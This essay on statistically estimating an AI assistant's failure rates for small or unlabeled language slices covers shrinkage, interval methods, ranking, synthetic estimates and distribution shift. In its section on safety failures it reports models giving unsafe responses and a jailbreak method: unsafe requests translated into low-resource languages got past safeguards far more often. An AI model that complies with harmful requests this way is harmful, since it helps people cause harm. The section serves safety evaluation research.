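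Efron and Morris's cap on shrinkage doesn't require a new distribution. Capping shrinkage at one standard error raises the average estimate for L from 7.7% to 11.4% when the true rate is 15%. Estimates for the ordinary languages become less accurate, because the cap also limits how far their lucky and unlucky results are shrunk. For a language with a true rate of 5%, the typical error rises from 1.3 to 2.1 points, which is still far below the direct estimate's 4.9. L's typical error hardly changes, because the estimate becomes less biased but noisier. The cap guards against a large understatement with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't provide an interval.

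### Intervals that allow for an odd slice

Armstrong and colleagues keep the shrunken estimate and widen the interval around it. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the true rates are normally distributed. If they aren't, even its average coverage can be as low as 74%. The worst case arises when the estimates give almost no weight to each slice's own data. Where that weight is at least 0.3, average coverage stays above 90%. L's weight is 0.275, just below that threshold.

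Armstrong and colleagues' robust interval uses a larger multiplier, chosen so that average coverage is at least 95% for every distribution with the same between-slice variance. For L, the multiplier widens the interval from 2.7%–12.8% to 0.2%–15.3%. If the true rate is 15%, an interval like this contains it about 60% of the time, up from 17%. The 95% guarantee still applies only to average coverage, and it assumes that the between-slice variance is known or well estimated. Their simulations used at least 100 units, and 20 languages provide much weaker evidence about that variance.

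Yu and Hoff, and later Burris and Hoff, keep the stronger promise and still borrow. A standard 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Their method divides the 5% unevenly, and the division can differ for each candidate rate $\theta$:

$$\left\{\theta:\; y_i+\sqrt{D_i}\,z_{0.05(1-s(\theta))} < \theta < y_i+\sqrt{D_i}\,z_{1-0.05\,s(\theta)}\right\}.$$

Here $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$, and $s(\theta)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The two chances of error always add up to 5%, so coverage is 95% for every slice if the sampling errors are normal with a known variance. The evaluator uses data from the other slices to choose $s(\theta)$, so that the interval is short when L's rate is close to what those data predict. If L is unlike the other slices, its interval gets longer but keeps its coverage. The guarantee holds only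 if the evaluator chooses $s(\theta)$ without using L's own labels.

However, this kind of borrowing shortens intervals only slightly. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1961 result implying that no method with 95% coverage for each slice can shorten the usual interval by more than 15% on average. In Burris and Hoff's simulations, the reduction ranged from 0.4% to 13%. For L, the method gives an interval of 5.1%–23.0%, compared with 5.4%–24.6% for the equivalent direct interval.

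On real radon data, the intervals were about a quarter shorter, probably because each county's variance was unknown and the method also borrowed information about it from other counties. Pass-or-fail grades don't allow this extra shortening, because the failure rate determines the variance. For a particular slice, the new interval can also be wider than the direct one, as it was for 5 of Yu and Hoff's 82 counties.

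Pass-or-fail grades also break the assumption of normal errors. The calculation for L uses the sampling variance at a 5% failure rate, and if the true rate is 15%, the interval's coverage is only about 82%. Lei and Si extended the method to proportions by combining it with the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals. In their ZIP code simulations, median coverage was above 95%, but the intervals were roughly 1.75 to 2 times as long as the hierarchical ones. Borrowing made them almost no shorter than ordinary Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals. Two ZIP codes, with about 160 and 130 tests, still had coverage below 95%.

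The table shows what the different intervals say about L after its three failures.

| Interval | What it promises | Result for L | How often it contains a true rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay–Herriot | Average coverage, if the model is right | 2.7%–12.8% | 17% |
| Fay–Herriot with web text | The same | 5.8%–13.3% | 2% |
| Robust empirical Bayes | Average coverage for any distribution with the same variance | 0.2%–15.3% | 60% |
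| Uneven division of the error | Coverage for each slice, if errors are normal | 5.1%–23.0% | 82% |
| Exact, from L's labels only | Coverage for each slice | 3.2%–37.9% | 98% |

The exact interval is still the safest choice for a claim specifically about L. Borrowing can save at most a little without weakening the guarantee, and nobody has yet shown that it saves anything for 20 pass-or-fail grades.

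### Which slice is worst?

A developer with limited time may want to rank the languages to decide which to fix first, but neither set of estimates gives a reliable picture of the worst language. If the 20 true rates and the estimation errors were normally distributed, the highest true rate would average about 10.6%. The highest direct estimate would average about 15.7%, because it combines a high true rate with bad luck. The highest shrunken estimate would average about 7.9%, because shrinkage reduces the real differences along with the noise. L's direct estimate of 15% and shrunken estimate of 7.7% are therefore about what we should expect from the worst-looking of 20 ordinary languages.

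When every language has the same number of labels and the regression has no predictors, shrinkage doesn't change the order of the languages, so it can't correct a mistaken ranking. Suppose L's true failure rate is 15% and the other 19 languages all have a rate of 5%. With 20 conversations per language, L has more failures than any other language 35% of the time, and has the most or ties for the most 57% of the time. With 100 conversations per language, it has more failures than any other about 91% of the time.

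When sample sizes differ, shrinkage can change the ranking, as it did for the cities in El Salvador, but the new order isn't always the right one. For example, a language K with 20 failures in 200 conversations has a direct estimate of 10%, below L's 15%, but a shrunken estimate of about 9%, above L's 7.7%. Which language is worse depends on the threshold used. Under the beta-binomial model, K has a 27% chance of a true failure rate above 10%, compared with 22% for L, but L has a 2.4% chance of a rate above 15%, compared with 0.2% for K.

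The right ranking therefore depends on the decision. To choose the languages with the highest expected failure rates, the evaluator should rank by the shrunken estimates, provided the model is sound. Chen proves that a method with close to the lowest achievable squared error is also close to optimal for this kind of selection. To find languages whose failure rates exceed a safety limit, she should rank by the probability of exceeding it and check whether the order changes under a mixture prior. If someone asks for the single worst language, she can report each language's probability of being the worst. With 20 labels per language, it may be that none of these probabilities is high, and a list of candidates would then be more accurate than a single name.

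She should also publish the direct intervals, with a warning about how she chose the slice. Even if all 20 languages had a true rate of 5%, there would be a 27% chance that at least one exact interval lay entirely above 5%. Armstrong and colleagues describe a version of their intervals for slices chosen because of extreme estimates. A simpler solution is to collect new labels for the candidates and use only those labels to judge them. In 60 new conversations, a language with a true rate of 15% would have six or more failures 90% of the time, compared with 8% of the time for a language with a true rate of 5%.

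## Can a slice with no labels be estimated? The case of rare languages

Suppose the assistant is about to launch in a twenty-first language, N, and nobody has graded any conversations in it. Most of the world's languages are in this position. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, notes that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. Without graded conversations, the evaluator cannot estimate N's failure rate directly. An AI judge could grade conversations in N, but there would be no labels to correct the judge's errors. The evaluator can still predict N's failure rate from the other languages.

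### A prediction and its margin of error

Survey statisticians call such a prediction a synthetic estimate. The Fay–Herriot formula produces one automatically. A slice with no labels has, in effect, an infinite sampling variance, so the weight on its own data is zero and only the regression remains:

$$\hat\theta_N = x_N^{\top}\hat\beta .$$

The only facts about N in this estimate are its predictors, such as the amount of web text in the language. The expected squared error has two parts:

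$$E\big[(\hat\theta_N-\theta_N)^2\big] = \sigma_v^2 + x_N^{\top}\,\text{Var}(\hat\beta)\,x_N .$$

The uncertainty in an estimate for a language with no labels comes from the between-slice variance and from uncertainty about the regression. Collecting more data in other languages reduces only the uncertainty about the regression.

In the running example, with no predictors, the estimate for N is the 5% average. Its standard error is about 3.3 points with 20 labels in each of the other 20 languages, and would still be 3.1 points with unlimited labels in each. In the unlimited case, an evaluator who left out the between-slice variance would report an interval from about 3.7% to 6.3%, which would exclude the true rate for about two in three new languages.

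The beta-binomial model gives a better interval for N, from about 0.9% to 12%. Under the same model, M's interval after 20 conversations without a failure was 0.6% to 9%. N's interval is not much wider, but it depends entirely on the assumption that N's failure rate comes from the same distribution as the other languages' rates.

### Fifteen languages, one left out at a time

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such predictions are for real AI systems, using school mathematics problems. They prepared 100 problem templates in each of 15 languages, including English, Arabic, Japanese, Estonian, Icelandic and Marathi. They filled each template with 20 sets of names and numbers, which gave 30,000 problems. Native speakers checked the translations, and the sums were the same in every language, so a low score in Marathi can't be due to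 harder arithmetic.

The researchers analyzed results from 35 models whose developers had published the weights, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 11 of these with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which made 46 versions in all. They then fitted a mixed model for the chance $p_{mlt}$ that version $m$ solves a problem from template $t$ in language $l$. In simplified form, it is

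$$\log\frac{p_{mlt}}{1-p_{mlt}} = x_{ml}^{\top}\beta + a_m + v_l + u_{ml} + c_t .$$

Here $a_m$ is the version's general ability and $c_t$ reflects the template's difficulty. The term $v_l$ covers whatever makes a language unusually hard or easy for all models, and $u_{ml}$ covers whatever is specific to one version in one language. The table shows the main predictors and their effects on a model of average size that starts at 50% accuracy.

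| Predictor | Change | Effect in log odds | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | About 3.6 times as many parameters | +1.77 | 85% |
| Web text in the language | About 7 times as many pages | +0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning | On instead of off | +0.67 | 66% |
| Grammatical distance from English | One standard deviation further | −0.25 | 44% |

Enevoldsen and colleagues recount that Lauscher and colleagues in 2020 and Blevins and Zettlemoyer in 2022 had already linked accuracy in a language to the amount of training text and to the language's similarity to English. Earlier studies had rarely estimated the effects of models and languages together. Estimating them together also showed that larger models and reasoning narrow the gap between languages with a lot of web text and languages with little, so a gap measured on small models overstates the gap for large ones.

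The language predictors explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to a version and a language. The unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 0.25 in log odds for languages and 0.58 for version–language pairs. Web text and grammar are therefore good predictors of which languages are hard for models in general, but poor predictors of which languages a particular model will struggle with. A developer about to launch an assistant in N needs the second kind of prediction.

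To test synthetic estimates, the researchers left out each language in turn, refitted the model to the other 14, and predicted the missing scores with $v_l$ and $u_{ml}$ set to zero. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points for a language's average over all versions and 6.0 points for a single version. Assuming that a version would do as well as it did on average in the other languages gave a typical error of nearly 10 points.

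An error of six points is small when scores range from near zero to 98%, but it is larger than the assistant's 5% failure rate. If the assistant's failure rates varied around their predictions as much as these mathematics scores did, measured in log odds, a predicted failure rate of 5% would have a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 15%.

### A model that failed in English

Some individual errors were much larger than the average. Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, although it averaged 59% in the other 14 languages and the regression predicted 75% for English. Both language predictors favored a high score, because English has more web text than any other language and its distance from English is zero. Olmo-3.1-32B scored 96% in English but 19% in Estonian, where several other large models also scored far below the regression's predictions. EuroLLM-22B scored 63% in English and 2% in Marathi.

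Such misses happen partly because the number of web pages in a language is the same for every model, so it can't explain why one model does badly where others do well. Each developer's choice of training data could explain more. English makes up about 90% of the pretraining text for the Olmo models, and their English scores were on average 42 points (Olmo 2) and 25 points (Olmo 3) above their scores in other languages. For EuroLLM, with about 50% English text, the gap was 7 points. Apertus, with about 40%, scored 21 points lower in English than in other languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that figures on each model's own training data would improve the predictions, but usually only the developer has those figures.

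Part of the variation may have little to do with mathematics, because the test counted an answer as wrong if it wasn't in the requested format. Models followed the format instruction 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. An evaluator who predicts failures in N has to predict formatting failures too.

### From 15 languages to thousands

Fifteen languages provide little information about how languages differ, no matter how many problems each one has. Fitting two language predictors leaves only about 12 independent pieces of evidence about the remaining variation. Even if the researchers had measured every language's difficulty perfectly, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of that variation would run from roughly 0.18 to 0.41 in log odds. The 15 also don't include the world's least documented languages, so a prediction for one of those would extrapolate beyond the data.

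*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two open models using a database that records grammatical and other features of 2,660 languages. The study turned 192 features into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language has one word for both "hand" and "arm". These questions test a model's knowledge about a language, which may differ from how well it uses the language.

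In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, the size of a language's Wikipedia was the best of eight predictors of accuracy. A six-level rating of the language's digital resources came second, grammatical distance from English third, and language family last. The result for language family is less informative than it looks, because linguists had chosen the 100 languages to be as unrelated as possible, so most had few relatives in the sample that a model could have used information from.

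The correlation between digital resources and accuracy was 0.60 to 0.73 in this sample, depending on the model, but only about 0.2 across all the languages. Many languages outside the sample have only a few recorded features, which makes their scores noisy. The rating also can't distinguish among the 2,191 languages in its lowest category, which include most of those for which an evaluator would want to predict accuracy.

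The number of speakers isn't a good guide to how well a model handles a language. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on translating Bible verses between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major translation benchmark. Siwu and Nkonya are both small languages, yet Siwu had the highest average score (25.7 out of 100), above widely spoken languages such as Twi and Ewe, and Nkonya had the lowest (11.7). Some of these Bible translations may have been in the models' training data, so the ranking might change with everyday text.

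A simple test of the system itself is a more promising predictor. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) tests models on translating single words, which requires only a bilingual word list and so works for more than 2,700 languages. Scores on this task correlate with the quality of full-sentence translations. Unlike a count of web pages, a word-translation score is specific to one model in one language, so it might have revealed that a model was weak in Estonian. An evaluator would first have to check, in languages with labels, how well the score predicts the failures she cares about.

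### Safety failures follow other patterns

Mathematics problems have one right answer in every language, and more web text in a language makes a model better at finding it. Early safety research suggested that models would also behave more dangerously in languages with less web text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little web text. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

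Newer results are less uniform. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and several other places. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models in a total of 61 configurations. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) ran a much smaller test of one older open model on a laptop.

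| Test | Languages | Cases per language, for each model or configuration | Unsafe or unacceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | 10 | Up to 699 prompts, one response each | 14.9% and 26.3% on average for the two models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 315 prompts, ten responses each | 2.3% to 28.1%, depending on the configuration |
| Gaikwad | 6 | 75 prompts, one response each | None in English, 6.7% to 10.7% in the others |

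In Zhang and colleagues' test, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. They included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Grok rarely misunderstood the requests, so the researchers don't think incomprehension explains its safer answers in other languages. In a sample they read, the English responses were detailed and compliant, while those in languages with fewer resources were brief refusals. With a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, though not all were the same models. A regression fitted to mathematics results, where languages with more web text have fewer failures, would have ranked English as the safest language for these systems.

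Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, except on privacy. On privacy prompts, the share of acceptable responses was lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category of harm. As in mathematics, knowing the language is not enough to predict how a particular model will do.

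These tests are large enough to estimate a language's overall rate but not much more. With 699 prompts and 15% of responses unacceptable, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Three of the five categories of harm had only 100 prompts per language, where the same 15% rate has a Wilson interval from 9% to 23%. In Cantonese, the institutes tested only part of the set.

We can conclude even less from Gaikwad's 75 prompts, which are too few to rank the languages other than English. The Wilson intervals for the rate of unsafe responses run from 3% to 15% for Tagalog, which had the lowest rate of the five, and from 5% to 20% for Swahili and Bengali, which had the highest. Pooling all five gives 35 unsafe responses in 375, compared with none in 75 for English, which is fairly strong evidence of some difference. But the 375 are the same 75 prompts in five translations, so they provide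 less information than 375 separate prompts would. A machine translated every prompt, and another machine graded every response.

Both shortcuts can distort the results. In the prompts Zhang and colleagues used, a request about how to hot-wire a car had become a request about how to warm one. Vij and colleagues found that people disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on fewer than 5% in four of the ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to validate judges separately in each language, which an evaluator can't do in N without labels.

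Developers' tests tend to cover languages where labels are easier to get. Anthropic tested the safeguards of Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and found minimal differences. All seven are widely spoken, so the result is weak evidence about a language like N.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict results in a language they had left out. Their statistical model used the results for each configuration and each prompt in the other nine languages, and it achieved an AUC (here, the chance of ranking a random safe result above a random unsafe one) of 0.875. This ranking is useful for choosing which prompts to test first in N. But AUC measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUC could still estimate N's overall failure rate at half its true value.

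### What the first ten labels are worth

Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated their predictions after adding a few randomly chosen templates in the language they had left out. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Templates in the new language | Error for one version | Error for the language's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
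| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Using one template made the predictions worse than using none. The likely reason is that a template's difficulty varied a great deal between languages, while the statistical model assumed it was the same in every language, apart from the language's general difficulty. When one template was hard in Estonian, the model treated the failures of dozens of versions on its 20 variants as strong evidence that Estonian itself was hard. This is another case of the clustering problem. A model with a term for each combination of template and language should give one template much less weight.

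Adding ten templates to the prediction reduced its typical error by 30%, from 6.0 points to 4.2. Judging by the benchmark's published standard errors, a direct estimate from ten templates alone would typically be off by about 5.5 points. The prediction without any labels was therefore about as accurate as a direct estimate from eight or nine templates.

Ten templates with 20 variants each make 200 problems, though, and every version attempted all of them. Ten graded conversations with one assistant provide much less information. In the running example, they would reduce the standard deviation for N only from 3.0 to about 2.7 points. Ten labels help more when the prediction is less accurate. If languages differed by 6 points instead of 3, they would reduce the standard deviation from 6.0 to about 4.4 points.

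The ten should be as different as possible. In the mathematics test, doubling the variants of each template from 5 to 10 reduced the standard error by only 6%, whereas doubling the number of templates reduces it by 29%. Native speakers should also check any translated cases. In Icelandic, scores on machine-translated problems differed from scores on the corrected versions by more than the researchers' 1-point margin.

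Ten labels can be enough to show that a prediction is badly wrong. Suppose an evaluator had given Apertus-70B ten different mathematics problems in English, planning to distrust the prediction if the model solved four or fewer. At its actual accuracy of 23%, the model would have solved four or fewer 94% of the time. At the predicted accuracy of 75%, it would have done so only 2% of the time.

The same approach works for an assistant with a predicted failure rate of 5%. Three or more failures in ten conversations would occur about 1% of the time if the prediction were right and 95% of the time if the true rate were 50%. At a true rate of 15%, they would occur only 18% of the time, so the check would usually miss a language as bad as L might be. With 200 labels and 20 unlabeled languages, an evaluator could grade ten conversations in each language and investigate any with three or more failures.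 If all 20 had a true rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in five.

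## What survives a change between testing and deployment?

All the estimates so far describe conversations like the ones the evaluator graded. After the assistant launches in L, its users may ask different questions, and its developer may replace the model. Researchers call such a difference between testing and deployment a distribution shift.

### Three kinds of change

The mix of cases within a slice can change. Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of ordinary chats in L and on 30% of medical questions. If medical questions make up 10% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. If they make up half of conversations after launch, the rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30%, or 16%, even though the assistant is no worse at either kind of conversation. This is called covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input does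 not.

The frequency of outcomes can also change. For example, a model might flag hospital patients who are likely to return within 30 days, missing 20% of those who do return and wrongly flagging 10% of those who don't. Where 10% of patients return, its overall error rate is 11%. On a ward where half return, it is 15%, although the model recognizes each type of patient as well as before. Researchers call this label shift: the true outcomes, or "labels", become more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as they did in the test.

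Finally, the system may perform differently on the same kind of case. If a model update raises the failure rate on medical questions from 30% to 40%, the rate for the 90/10 mix rises from 4.8% to 5.8%. Failure rates can also rise without an update. As users come to trust the assistant, they may leave out details they used to give, which makes their medical questions harder to answer well.

### Reweighting the test cases

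If only the mix has changed, the evaluator can still use the old labels. She weights each test case by how much more common its kind is in deployment than in the test:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{deploy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)\,y_j, \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)} .$$

Here $x_j$ describes case $j$, $y_j$ is 1 for a failure, and $p(x)$ is the share of cases of kind $x$. In the example, a medical question gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a chat gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To compute these weights, the evaluator needs only a count of the deployment conversations of each kind, without labels.

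With only 20 labels, however, a few cases dominate the result. If 18 of L's 20 conversations are chats and 2 are medical questions, a failure on a medical question adds 25 points to the estimate and a failure in a chat adds less than 3. L had three failures. The reweighted estimate is 8% if all three were in chats, 31% if one was on a medical question, and 53% if two were. The effective sample size measures how much information the weights cost:

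$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

For L it is about 7. At the true rates of 2% and 30%, the reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, twice that of an estimate from 20 conversations drawn from the new mix. A random test sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no medical questions, in which case no choice of weights can help.

Analysts often cap the weights to make the estimate steadier, but this adds bias. If medical questions made up 80% of deployment, their weight would be 8 and the true failure rate would be 24.4%. With the weight capped at 5, the estimate would average about 15%. The evaluator could instead estimate the medical failure rate from all 20 languages and apply L's new mix to it, but she would have to assume that medical questions are about as hard for the assistant in L as in the other languages.

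### Why gaps between slices can mislead

Differences in mix also complicate comparisons between slices. Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of chats and on 30% of medical questions in both English and L. Medical questions make up 5% of English conversations and 30% of those in L, and the rest are chats. The overall failure rates are then 3.4% in English and 10.4% in L. People using L encounter failures about three times as often, even though the assistant handles each type of conversation equally well in both languages. The developer should improve its medical answers in every language, since work on L's grammar would not close the gap.

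Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as illness, should have different error rates for different groups. Even the most accurate possible model usually does, because some groups contain more hard-to-predict cases. If the groups differ only in their mix of cases, the gap disappears once the evaluator reweights them to a common mix. If they differ only in how common the outcome is, and the model doesn't use group membership, the gap disappears when she compares people with the same outcome. She therefore has to decide how the groups differ before she can interpret a gap.

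Failure rates are harder to compare across languages when failures are more likely to be graded in one language than in another. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in both English and language L. A grader sees half of the English failures but only a fifth of those in L, where users complain less. The grader also sees a tenth of the successes in each language. The graded cases would show a failure rate of 36% in English and 18% in L. Reweighting by topic wouldn't correct this, because whether a case is graded depends on whether it failed.

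Pfohl and colleagues find that the best possible model for each group remains the best in the full population if the selection of cases depends only on group membership or only on the cases' recorded features. If selection also depends on the outcome, the model may no longer be the best, and the same risk score may correspond to different actual risks in different groups. The selected data alone are not enough to detect this problem.

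### The same data, different error rates

Suppose the hospital model used to flag 17% of patients and now flags 45%, and nobody yet knows which of the new patients will return. At least three explanations fit the old labels and the new flag rate.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|
| Half of patients return, up from 10% | How often the model flags patients who return and patients who don't | 15% |
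| More patients are of the kind the model flags | How often flagged and unflagged patients return | 25% |
| The model wrongly flags 41% of patients who don't return, up from 10% | The share who return, and the share of them the model misses | 39% |

With more unlabeled patients, the evaluator could measure the 45% more precisely but still couldn't tell which row is right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this difficulty is general. Let $p_s(x,y)$ be the distribution of inputs and true outcomes in the test, and $p_t(x)$ the distribution of inputs in deployment. Even if the evaluator knows both exactly, she can work out an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy only if her assumptions allow only one $p_t(y\mid x)$, the chance of each outcome for each input in deployment.

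Garg and colleagues' proof starts with two different versions of $p_t(y\mid x)$ that both fit the available data. A classifier could answer "no" wherever the first version makes "yes" more likely than the second does, and "yes" wherever the first makes it less likely. Its error rate would then be higher under the first version. Because both versions fit the data, no calculation from those data can show which error rate is correct. Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of estimating accuracy without new labels depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, even if nobody states it.

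The problem can arise even when the inputs don't change. Suppose people in L ask the same medical questions as before, but doctors have changed the recommended dose of a common drug. Answers that used to be correct are now failures, and nothing in the unlabeled conversations shows this.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, make a weaker assumption than some other methods by allowing the outcome and a few features to change together. In their example, the share of customers who leave a company rises in some states and falls in others, but customers in the same state with the same outcome otherwise look as they did before. If the unchanged features are informative enough to tell the possible changes apart, the unlabeled data determine the new error rate. On real data, their method reduced the estimation error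 by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But the guarantee requires that few features change, and unlabeled data can't confirm that.

### When the population and the data pipeline change together

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show the consequences a wrong assumption can have. They study a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service won't renew their subscriptions. A drop in recorded listening could mean that users are losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. It could also mean that a fault in the data pipeline has replaced some users' activity with zeros, in which case their behavior hasn't changed but the model is receiving wrong information.

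The researchers simulated each cause alone and then both together, and estimated the model's F1 score in each case. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing users the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which matches new cases to similar old ones and reuses the old outcomes. The table gives the average error in the estimated score.

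| What happened | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it was designed to handle. When both changes happened, keeping the old score would have been better than using either method.

Leest and colleagues propose using records from the pipeline, such as a log of failed table lookups. They reproduce the recorded fault in the old labeled data and then reweight those data, using only features that the fault didn't affect. In the streaming data with missing values, this combined method had an average error in estimated accuracy of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. It was also usually the most accurate method on the other data sets, but on loan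 data the F1 score from the old test was sometimes a better estimate.

These tests used real data with simulated faults, and the main comparisons assumed that engineers had identified every fault. In week 8 of a twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of users who left had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. True outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a real company would have learned of the drop more than a month late.

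An AI assistant can have similar faults, such as a search tool that stops returning documents in L's script. If the logs record failed searches, the developer can rerun old graded conversations with the search tool switched off and grade the new answers. If they don't, the evaluator may mistake the fault for a change in what users ask.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator that uses the system's confidence in its answers. Suppose the assistant failed on 5% of test cases. The evaluator finds the confidence score that 5% of test cases fall below. If 12% of deployment cases fall below the same score, she estimates a failure rate of 12%. Some answers above that score will be wrong and some below it will be right, but the estimate is still correct if these two groups are equal in number in deployment, as they were in the test.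 If the assistant becomes confidently wrong about a new kind of question, the estimate will be too low.

Agreement-based estimators compare two models trained the same way from different random starting points. The estimated error rate is the share of deployment cases on which the two models disagree. This estimate is accurate only if disagreement is as common as error. If both models learned the same mistake, they will agree on it and the estimator will miss it.

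Garg and colleagues tested both on image classifiers and found that new subpopulations were especially difficult. For example, a classifier might be trained on some species in a broad class of animals and then tested on other species in that class. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for four sets of image classes.

| Image classes | Confidence, familiar subpopulations | Confidence, new subpopulations | Agreement, familiar subpopulations | Agreement, new subpopulations |
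|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 29.6 |

The confidence method was better throughout, but an error of 7 to 18 points is too large to tell a 5% failure rate from a 15% one. Both methods also did worst on groups missing from the earlier data, the kind of case that matters most for a rare slice.

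Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, note that methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence scores tend to overestimate it when real populations change, because the scores stay high for inputs unlike the training data. To correct this, they add a distance check that counts an answer as wrong if the input lies further from the training data, in the model's internal representation, than 99% of familiar cases. Across 13 image tasks, this typically reduced the estimation error by 27% compared with the best earlier method.

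The check replaces one assumption with another, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input. It also needs access to the model's internal representations, which outside evaluators of a commercial assistant rarely have.

### When every slice shifts together

Shrinkage does not protect against a change that affects all the slices. Suppose a model update raises the failure rate by 5 points in all 20 languages. The old labels still average 5%, so shrinkage pulls L's estimate toward a value that is now 5 points too low. Old labels from more languages would have the same error. If L's rate rose from 5% to 10% and the evaluator collected 20 new labels in L alone, shrinking their failure rate toward the old average would give about 6.4% on average.

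A hierarchical model can include time as a further level. If $\theta_{it}$ is the failure rate in language $i$ during period $t$, a simple version is

$$\theta_{it}=\mu+v_i+u_t+e_{it},$$

where $v_i$ is the lasting difference between languages, $u_t$ is a shift that all languages share in one period, and $e_{it}$ is a change specific to one language in one period. The spread of past values of $u_t$ indicates how far the next release might move every language at once.

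But each period supplies only one value of $u_t$, however many languages and labels it includes. Suppose the average failure rates under the last four releases were 5%, 4%, 6% and 5%, all measured without error. If the shared shifts are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the next release's average runs from 2.1% to 7.9%. The interval is valid only if the next release is a draw from the same distribution as the last four. This is the same exchangeability assumption as before, applied to periods instead of languages. If the developer replaces the model with one of a different design, the earlier failure rates may predict the next one poorly.

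Borrowing across languages becomes useful again once new labels arrive. Ten new labeled conversations in each of the 20 languages would be enough to estimate an average failure rate of 10% with a standard error of about 2 points. If the languages shifted together, L's estimate could move with that average, even though L has only ten new labels of its own.

### Predicting a new model from old ones

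Developers can test a new model on a few questions and predict the rest of its results from those of earlier models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 such methods in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could use the earlier models' answers to all the questions, but only 50 answers from the new model. When the researchers chose the "new" models at random, the best method's error was on average 42% smaller than the error from using the new model's score on 50 random questions as the estimate.

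They then made the test more realistic by fitting the methods to the worst half of the models and predicting the best 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the methods.

| Method | New models like the old ones, 50 questions | Better models, 50 questions | Better models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the most predictive question set | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
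| Predictions corrected with the new model's answers | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

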